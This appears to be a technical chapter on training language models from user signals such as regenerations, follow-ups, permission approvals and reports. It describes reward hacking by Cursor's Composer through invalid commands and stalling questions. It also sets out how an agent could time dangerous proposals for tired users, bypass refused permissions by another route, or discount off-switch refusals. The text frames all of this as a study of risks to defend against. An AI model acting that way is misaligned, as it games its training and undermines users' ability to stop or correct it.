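| Warm over formal | Yes | She had just seen the formal version and went back for the warm one |
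| Warm over short | Yes, a little less firmly | She could have gone back to the short version too, but may not have remembered it well |
| Short over formal, or formal over short | No | She used neither |

A common shortcut is to assume that users stop once they are satisfied, and so to treat the last version as the preferred one. In this example, that would create two preference pairs, formal over warm and formal over short. But the user copied one of the two earlier versions, which contradicts one pair, and nothing supports the other. The last version she requested was not the one she chose. The shortcut is more reliable when the interface discards old versions, because the user can then use only the last one, but she may have accepted it because she was tired of waiting.

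It would also be wrong to treat every regenerated response as bad. She regenerated the warm version, and it was the one she used.

A response can be good even if the user doesn't copy it, as Wang and colleagues stress. Comparing versions of the same reply largely avoids this problem, since the employee clearly needed a text and copied one of the three. If she had copied the greeting from one version and the apology from another, the developer could infer that both had something the third lacked, but not which of the two was better.

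The pairs also assume that she looked at every version, which her reading behavior can help check. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, people tended to spend more time on responses they liked and to read them to the end. Reading time is therefore useful evidence, but the developer shouldn't require a complete reading before accepting a pair, because that would discard clear judgments such as rejecting an email at its first sentence. Checking that each version was on the screen for a few seconds is enough to exclude the ones she never saw.

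The two justified pairs come from a single choice, and a developer who trains on them separately counts it twice. The formula for a choice from a set of options avoids this:

$$P(\text{warm}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{warm}}}}{e^{r_{\text{short}}} + e^{r_{\text{warm}}} + e^{r_{\text{formal}}}}$$

If the reward model scores all three versions equally, this probability is 1/3 and the loss is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Treating the choice as two separate pairs would give a loss of $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.39$. The difference grows with the number of versions. A user who generates twenty slogans and copies one would contribute nineteen pairs, as many as nineteen users who each compared two responses.

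### Chai's reversal

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested whether using regenerations, which they call retries, as a target signal could make the app more engaging. Their chatbot was small and weak by today's standards, but the experiment is still useful because it compared several target signals by what users did over the following month.

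The researchers labelled logged responses automatically. The continuation label counted a response as good if the user kept the conversation going. The no-retry label counted it as good unless the user had regenerated it. A combined label required both. The researchers trained one reward model on each label and left the chatbot unchanged. For every message, the chatbot wrote four candidate responses and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. A separate group of new users tried each reward model for 30 days, and another group used the chatbot without one.

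| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The figures are relative changes from the group without a reward model. Of the three labels, the continuation label lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. The no-retry label barely lengthened conversations but improved retention about twice as much. A developer who chose the target by conversation length would have picked the worst label for retention.

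The retention figures have margins of about ±4.5 points. If these are standard errors, the combined label beat the continuation label by almost three standard errors, and the no-retry label beat the continuation label by two. The combined label beat the no-retry label by less than one standard error, so the experiment doesn't show that adding continuation to the no-retry label helped.

Fewer retries can't explain the reversal, because the retry rate fell by about the same amount in all three groups. A more plausible explanation is that the two labels contain different kinds of error. A conversation can end because the user has to leave, and a response can prolong it by leaving something unresolved, whereas a retry is a deliberate reaction to a particular response. The result also fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which longer sessions need not benefit the user. But Irvine and colleagues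 didn't measure benefit, and retention is only a proxy for benefit, since people may return to a companion app because they have become dependent on it.

The experiment is a good reason to compare candidate targets in a randomized test that measures something closer to the intended quality than conversation length. Conversation length was bound to make the continuation label look good, much as votes made GPT-4o look good in OpenAI's live test, and Irvine and colleagues were not surprised by the longer conversations.

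Star ratings looked weak in the same study. The app asked users to rate 5% of responses, and 84.3% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. The model trained to predict four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, with a margin of ±2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. Avoiding bad responses seems to have mattered more than pursuing top ratings. However, the researchers judged the star-based models only by conversation length. The no-retry label did poorly on that measure in the 30-day test but did well on retention, so star ratings may be worth testing on retention too.

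### What users write next

Unlike a regeneration, a follow-up message contains words, but its presence alone is an ambiguous signal. Participants in *MonitrLLM* reported a failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up prompts and in 12.0% of those without. Follow-ups are therefore a warning sign, although most conversations that contained them had no reported failure. Their frequency also depends on the task. They appeared in 80.0% of coding conversations and 30.8% of brainstorming ones. One participant sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation four out of five, and estimated that about a tenth of the model's information was inaccurate.

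Developers have built opposite labels from the same event. Chai and Meta counted a user's next message as a sign of engagement, while Cursor tracks dissatisfied follow-ups to its coding agent as a sign of failure. Both can be reasonable, but only the second requires somebody or something to read the message. Nie and colleagues found that reward models trained on user signals at Meta relied too heavily on the mood of earlier messages and too little on the quality of the latest response. They used predictions of continuation and thumbs-up only to help choose among sampled responses, and kept them out of reinforcement learning. (They mention regeneration as a possible signal, but it isn't among the five they report trying.)

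Feedback in follow-up messages can be hard to identify. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the opening prompt in 109 conversations from two public logs, LMSYS and WildChat. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information. The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat ones, though praise was rare. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, label the messages, it found only 36% of those with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models may well do better, but a developer should check a sample by hand before training on such labels.

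The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others. When the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests, in some cases to get around its safety training. A developer who rewards all praise would therefore reward the model for complying with such requests.

The researchers then tested whether negative feedback could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write better versions of responses that users had complained about, either with the user's complaint or from the original prompt alone. They trained two small open models to imitate the new responses. The table shows the scores for one of them, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer, more demanding ones.

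| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Complained-about responses, rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Complained-about responses, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |
| Random responses, rewritten | 6.19 | 28.7 |

Using the content of the complaints gave the best score on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench, where the model scored below its starting point. A simpler method, which encouraged praised responses and discouraged criticized ones, left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score to 24.3.

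The researchers suggest that WildBench's prompts are already explicit about what the user wants, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely. For example, a user who receives a chart may then ask for a label on the vertical axis. The rewritten chart has the label, but the original prompt never mentioned one, so the model learns to add things nobody requested. The language model that graded the answers could also account for part of the apparent loss, an explanation Don-Yehiya and colleagues give for many such results.

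### Scoring each word in hindsight

A complaint usually concerns part of a response, but a label of "good" or "bad" covers all of it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) score each token (a word or piece of one) separately, based on the user's reply. Their method is a form of *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from its own output under better conditions, in this case already knowing how the user will reply.

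1. Take a prompt $x$, the response $y$ and the user's next message $o$ from the log.
2. Compute the probability that the model gives each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
3. Add the user's message to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message that should guide the answer. Compute the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new response.
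4. Score each token by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.
5. Adjust the model so that tokens with positive scores become more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable when it sees the prompt alone.

The score for token $i$ is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<i}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the response.

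In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. Suppose, for illustration, that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.70 to 0.72 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.03. "YES" then scores $\ln(0.72/0.70) \approx 0.03$, and the comma scores $\ln(0.03/0.60) \approx -3.0$. Training on these scores barely changes the answer but discourages the model from continuing after it, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against both.

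The researchers trained several open models on 14,000 real conversations with about 50,000 replies. They first used a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, then repeated the Qwen3-8B training on a random sample of the same size.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, filtered data | Qwen3-8B, random data | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
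| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard (math and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on everything with the filtered data. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained far more on general requests but got worse at math and coding, and two versions of Olmo3-7B improved only slightly. Many of the differences are about a point and could be due to chance. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged responses, which older GPT models had written, lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those responses.

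The method handles changes of subject well. If a user receives an email draft and then asks for 27 × 4, the question hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so their scores stay close to zero. Chai's continuation label would have counted the same message as a success.

The method can also adapt a model to one person quickly. With a simulated user who liked concise and casual answers, the trained model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model's behavior soon reversed too. They warn that users could steer a model toward unsafe behavior in the same way, since the method doesn't distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation.

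The method also doesn't check whether the user is right. If the shop's employee replies that refunds take ten days, the token "three" will rightly get a strongly negative score. But if the draft correctly says ten days and she insists on three, a model that accepts her correction will penalize "ten". The method could therefore make a model's tendency to give in to users permanent. Even when the correction is true, if the shop's policy isn't in the prompt, the model may learn to avoid promising three days to customers of other shops, where three days is correct.

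### When politeness looks like success

Many unhappy users thank the assistant and leave instead of correcting it. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied how this affects a small model that learns from its own work. Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. That night, the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp completed 127 runs of this cycle, each lasting between two weeks and a year of simulated time, and mainly varied who or what judged the attempts.

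Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online store where the model had to find and buy what the user described. The table shows the average scores in the first comparison after 14 days, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model started at about 13.

| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
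| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves did well at first, reaching about 50 by the end of the first week, and then declined. In runs that lasted a year, models that also received user feedback ended at an average of 5, while one that learned from true outcomes was still at 61.

Kongsilp then gave the judging to a separate model, which read the user's request and reaction but never saw what the shopping model had done. The judge wasn't trained during the run, so the shopping model couldn't influence its standards. This worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly. With more realistic users, three of five runs collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each, the judge had accepted one to three failures because the user had been polite. One user had asked for loafers and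 received nothing, but said "thank you so much for trying" before leaving. The judge gave this the top score with 92% confidence. The two runs without such mistakes on the first night reached 55 and 57.

A few examples could do this much damage partly because the model had few others to learn from that night. The skill was also narrow, since successful models mainly learned to complete a purchase. The collapsed models had almost stopped buying anything.

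The next version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and scored the reaction only if so. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. It also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five runs were between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up.

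By day 60, however, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the model that learned from true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined. The small number of lessons alone may not explain it, since some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

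Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the share of failures among a model's lessons correlated at −0.81 with its final score. Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces almost nothing but failures to learn from. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since the models had not yet diverged. In the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven models learned from a failure that night, and six of them finished with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

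### Thanks from users who could not see the result

Reading users' reactions more accurately can catch insincere thanks, but some users sincerely thank the assistant for work that has failed. Kongsilp tested this with $\tau^2$-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database. In one case, a customer asked the model to cancel all their flights and called the result perfect, although the model hadn't completed the task.

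The judge classified such reactions correctly, and 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures that customers had thanked the model for. After 30 days of learning from them, the larger of the two models completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. Training on these failures wasn't the only cause of the decline, since models that learned only from true successes also fell, from 23% to 13%. Most of those successes came from airline tasks, and the models got worse at other work. The effect of the thanks is clearer on the airline tasks, where models that learned from true outcomes finished at 35%, compared with 2% for those that learned from customers' reactions.

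These numbers are weak evidence of how a commercial assistant would fare. The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and Kongsilp notes that larger ones may judge their own work better. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the behavior of those in WebShop. Most comparisons used three to five runs per judge. The instructions for the improved judge included an example very close to the give-up that the earlier judge had misjudged. Only the models trained without true outcomes got to retry failed purchases and learn from the retries, so the training signal was not the only difference between the groups.

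But the main conclusion, that a user's reaction contains no information the user didn't have, doesn't depend on the model's size or how realistic the users were. If the shop's employee had thanked the assistant for the refund email, no analysis of her message could have revealed the false promise. The developer can therefore act on a complaint that an email is too long without checking anything, but should look up the policy before acting on a complaint that the refund period is wrong.

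Kongsilp suggests that models might learn more from what users do later, because a returned product or a cancelled booking can reveal a failure that nobody noticed at the time, as the customer's complaint did in the refund case.

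## Accepting and refusing what the model proposes

Some products ask the user to accept or refuse a proposal before it takes effect. A code editor shows a suggested line in gray, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, asks for permission before some actions. These decisions are attractive training data because users answer almost every proposal, whereas they never vote on most responses. A user can also prevent damage by refusing an action, while a thumbs-down comes only afterward.

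### What a refusal can mean

Suppose the shop's assistant offers to send the refund email itself, and the employee clicks "cancel". She may have spotted the wrong refund period in the draft, which would make it a bad draft. She may have wanted to phone the customer first, and might have accepted the same draft an hour later. She may like the draft but think it too risky to let software send mail in her name. Or the box may have appeared while she was typing and she closed it unread, in which case the click is no evidence about the draft.

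Whether programmers accept a suggestion depends partly on what they are doing when it appears. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type. They used data from 21 programmers who had labelled what they were doing at each of 1,096 suggestions. A model that predicted acceptance from the logged data alone was right 61.9% of the time. Adding the programmer's activity raised this to 83.6%. Ordinary logs don't record that activity, so a developer who trains on them will treat some suggestions as bad when they were only badly timed.

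Users often object to an agent's action because it doesn't fit the task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

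In a typical case from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, a user asked for a change to a README file. The agent began running installation commands, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The commands themselves may have been fine. A developer who labelled them as bad would teach the model to avoid installing software, but the mistake was installing it in response to that request.

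### Approval by habit

Acceptance is easier to misread than refusal because people often approve without looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are able to refuse. The high approval rate for permission prompts doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe.

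Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

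Even so, the result suggests that an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and users refuse 13.6% of those and 3% of safe ones. Then 0.9% of approved commands are dangerous, compared with 4.4% of refused ones. A refusal is therefore more informative than an approval, but most refusals still concern safe commands.

Users described the same habit in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. Some interviewees blamed tiredness and deadlines. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

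Careful users are hard to identify, so a developer can't easily solve this by trusting only them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance. Respondents who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%).

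The log also contains actions that nobody approved individually. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. Counting these actions as accepted would turn one decision, perhaps made in a hurry, into thousands of positive labels. The developer should record whether a prompt appeared and for how long, and discard approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the prompt.

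### Acceptance and programmers' performance

Dangerous commands are rare, so a developer may care more about whether acceptance reflects everyday usefulness. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The RealHumanEval*, using models that are now long outdated. They gave 243 people, mostly students, 35 minutes of short programming tasks. Some worked alone, and others had an AI model that either completed their code or answered questions in a chat window.

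| Model | Suggestions accepted | Time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds shorter |

(The times combine code completion and chat, while the acceptance rates cover completion only. People without AI took about 400 seconds per task.)

The larger CodeLlama had the lowest acceptance rate of the three models, although people who used it finished faster than those who used the smaller one. Participants complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code. However, neither the difference in acceptance rates (5% versus 9%) nor the 64-second time saving was statistically significant, so the study shows that acceptance can be a poor guide but not how often it is.

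The researchers also checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama was kept more often than code from the smaller CodeLlama, which matches the task completion times. Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it formatted, then delete it. They were also 3 to 10 times more likely to accept suggestions they had requested, so a product can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer unrequested suggestions, even if its code is no better.

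GitHub's later experience supports the concern. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub explains that it originally optimized Copilot for acceptance, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

The 2023 Copilot study had found signs of this bias. The researchers trained a model to predict acceptance, then had it rank correct solutions to 164 programming problems cut off at different points. When the prompt already contained some lines of the solution, the top-ranked version for more than 60 problems stopped within the first fifth of the code. For at least 40, it was a single token. A fragment gives the programmer less to object to, but it also saves less work. (Copilot's own suggestions may have been short, which could explain part of the result.)

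Rewarding length can lead a model to pad its completions. An early version of GitHub's newer training produced overly long completions filled with comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

### When doing nothing earns zero

A model trained on acceptance must also learn when to propose nothing. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and many come at moments when nobody could guess what the programmer will type next. Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a refused one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. Showing a suggestion then pays only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. In general, if acceptance earns $G$ and refusal costs $L$, the model should make a proposal when

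$$pG - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user accepts.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the model had mainly stopped showing suggestions they would have refused.

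That works well for code completion, where the programmer loses very little when the model suggests nothing. An agent that has been given a task is different. Suppose, for example, that an accepted edit scores 1, a refused edit scores −3 and asking a question scores 0. If $p$ is the probability of acceptance, proposing an edit has an expected score of $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$, so the model should propose one only when acceptance is more than 75% likely.

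Suppose the model has 100 tasks, each with a 70% chance that the user accepts its edit. If it attempts them all, users get 70 edits they want, but the model's total reward is $70 - 90 = -20$. If it only asks questions, its reward is zero, so the best policy under this reward is to do no work. Asking a question can be worthwhile if the answer raises the chance of acceptance to, for example, 85%, because the edit's expected reward is then 0.4. But if the answer leaves the chance at 70%, the model does best to keep asking questions.

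One remedy is to penalize leaving the task undone. If a task that ends without an edit scores −1, editing becomes the better choice whenever $4p - 3 > -1$, which means the probability of acceptance, $p$, is above 50%. The model would then attempt all 100 tasks, and could still ask a question when the answer would help.

The numbers should reflect what proposals cost users. Mozannar and colleagues derive a threshold from the programmer's time. Under their assumptions, a suggestion isn't worth showing if the probability of acceptance is below

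$$P^* = \frac{\text{time to check} + \text{time spent waiting}}{\text{time to write it oneself} - \text{time to correct the suggestion}}$$

If checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, correcting it takes 10, writing the code takes 60 and there is no wait, then the threshold is 10%. A penalty that set the threshold at 75% would hide many useful suggestions. But 75% is far too low for an agent proposing to delete customer records, so the same penalty for every refusal can't suit both cases.

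No penalty fixes habitual approval, because $p$ is the chance that the user accepts the action, not the chance that it is right. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. With a reward of 1 for approval and −3 for refusal, such a command would earn $0.864 - 3 \times 0.136 \approx 0.46$ on average. Late in a session, when testers refused only about 5%, it would earn 0.80. The model would learn to propose dangerous commands and, if it could detect tiredness, to wait until users were tired before proposing them.

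### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor encountered the problem with zero rewards when it trained its coding agent, Composer, on live use. Jackson and colleagues (March 2026) describe a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Older data would make Cursor more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

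In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. The company published these figures about its own product without margins of error or sample sizes. The faster responses alone may have pleased users. Whether an edit stays in the code is still a better sign than whether the user accepts it, because the user has had time to run the code, although edits with unnoticed bugs also stay.

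Both of the reward hacks that Cursor describes let its model, Composer, avoid a penalty. In one, Composer issued invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. In the other, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted questions when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged further questions. The share of responses with edits would have collapsed if the developers hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Cursor doesn't publish the formula, but the incentive resembles the one in the example with 100 tasks.

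Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done. They say each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is fair for the clarifying questions, which annoy people and show up in a simple count, but less convincing for failures that users can't see. Their argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, but a user who approves a harmful command out of habit rewards the model without reporting a problem.

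### A refusal is also an instruction

A user who clicks "deny" gives the developer evidence and also tells the agent not to do something. If she was busy or hadn't read the request, the developer may have good reason to give her click little weight in training, but the agent still shouldn't carry out the action.

The off-switch game, a simple model of a robot and a person, is the best-known argument that an agent could learn to obey simply by treating refusals as evidence. In the version presented in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot wants to maximize the person's utility but is unsure how much utility $U$ a certain action would bring her. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

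Suppose she always allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains the robot

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(U, 0)\right] - \max\left(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\right)$$

The robot's expected gain from letting the human decide is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm her. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because the human will use it only when that makes her better off.

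*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant considers every value between −40 and 60 equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice will approve 60% of the time, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking immediately is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The incentive to ask shrinks from 8 to 0.5 because the assistant is surer that she wants the booking. Learning successfully from feedback would therefore weaken the assistant's reason to obey it.

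The assistant's small remaining incentive to ask is easily lost because, as Neth points out, it may misread Alice's answer. If it mistakes "yes" for "no" or the reverse with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, and booking without permission becomes the better choice once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. In the less certain case, the threshold is about 31%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes discount people's decisions. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But a coding agent could apply the same reasoning to a tired programmer. If people approve by habit and refuse at random, their answers carry no information about $U$, and in the model the robot then gains nothing by waiting for them. An agent that treated refusals only as evidence would therefore have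 the least reason to obey the users who were paying the least attention, even though those users most need to be able to stop it.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to cases where the person and the AI see different things. An AI will always defer to a perfectly rational person who knows everything, but when each has only partial information, the AI can have a reason to disable the switch. Giving the person more information can even make the AI defer less. A coding agent that has read thousands of files often knows things that the user looking at the prompt doesn't.

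### If the reward estimate is wrong

The main objection to relying on the off-switch game is that it assumes the robot has a sound idea of what the person might value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot whose programmers had a 10% chance of making a sign error in its reward function. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, while a safe action is always worth 1. If the reward function contains the error, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

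The faulty robot always prefers the risky action. It can learn from an instruction to stop which of the two cases it is in, but it rates acting above stopping in both, so it carries on. The result is a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5, and the person has no strategy that makes the total positive. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to stop when told, the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it does anything else. That earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

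A reward model trained on users' clicks is likely to contain mistakes. If habitual approvals have taught it to score a dangerous command highly, one refusal from an attentive user won't change that score much. The command will still be the highest-scoring action, and only the refusal will keep the agent from running it. The agent should therefore obey a refusal whatever the reward estimate. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a formal version of this rule that ranks deference strictly above task reward, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. A permission system outside the model can provide part of the same protection by blocking the denied command.

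Blocking one command isn't enough if the agent can reach the same result another way. Carey shows that even a robot hard-coded to stop may avoid situations in which a person could stop it. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by some other route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. Users often want the agent to look for an alternative, so Salerno and colleagues recommend letting them say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. The shop's employee might mean "don't send this draft" or "don't contact this customer", and a single "cancel" button can't distinguish the two.

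When developers use a refusal as evidence about quality, they should record the user's reason and weight the refusal by whether the user had read the request. A refusal is also an instruction, which applies whether or not the user gave a reason or read the request. Developers should therefore count it as a failure if the agent gets around a refusal, even when the user later likes the result.

The penalties also have to make asking permission safer for the agent than not asking. Suppose a permission request has a 60% chance of approval. With a reward of 1 for approval and −3 for refusal, the expected reward for asking is −0.6. If the agent can do the same thing through a script that triggers no prompt, and the user keeps the result, it gets 1. Training on those rewards would teach the agent to stop asking. The developer can avoid this by giving no penalty for a refused request when the agent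 had good reason to ask, and a penalty of more than 3 for acting without permission when it was needed.

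## Explicit reports as the target signal

Users who refuse a proposed action seldom give a reason, but many products ask for one when users file a report. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* describes a form that asks for a category, a description of the content and an explanation of why it breaks the law or the company's rules. A developer can learn much more from a report like this than from a vote. The employee's report about the refund email would name the three-day promise, whereas a thumbs-down could have been about the tone.

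Reports can also reveal serious harm that nobody had thought to test for. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) give the GPT-4o update as an example in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. People complained on social media that ChatGPT was validating conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking their medication. These informal reports exposed a problem that OpenAI's live test had missed.

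People other than the user can also report a model's behavior. In one of Dai and colleagues' imagined reports, a model has been telling the reporter's partner for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". The partner would be unlikely to complain. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in. But this wouldn't have helped the shop's customer, who received only an email with no link to the conversation behind it.

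### From complaint to training label

Google documents most of the path from a report to a change in the model. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* explains that a user clicks "Bad response" below an answer and can then choose a reason and add a comment. Google receives the conversation with the feedback. Trained staff review it, and Google uses it to improve its models, for instance to help them avoid unsafe responses.

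Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes what reviewers do with the chats they receive. They assess whether a response was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one, which Google uses to improve later responses. (This describes reviewed chats in general, so reported ones may follow a slightly different path.)

In a process like this, the training label comes from the reviewer, and the report mainly determines which responses the reviewer sees. Suppose a reviewer receives the employee's report, looks up the refund policy and changes "three days" to "ten days". The two drafts form a preference pair that differs only in the refund period, which the employee's own edit did not change.

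Rejected reports are useful too. If someone reports a correct email because ten days is too long to wait, the reviewer can label the email as good. The model then gets an example of honest bad news that drew a complaint.

Review only works if people keep reporting. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how a campaign group posing as a 13-year-old filed 20 reports about harmful ChatGPT responses in 2025 and received one reply in two weeks. OpenAI may have read the other 19, but the group had no way to know. Writers and journalists in PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* use that phrase to describe reporting abuse to social media platforms. People who expect no answer have less reason to report the next problem, so a fall in reports may only mean that users have given up.

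### What silence is worth

Even willing users report very few responses. Suppose an assistant writes a million responses, 0.5% of them harmful, and users report 2% of the harmful ones and 0.005% of the rest.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
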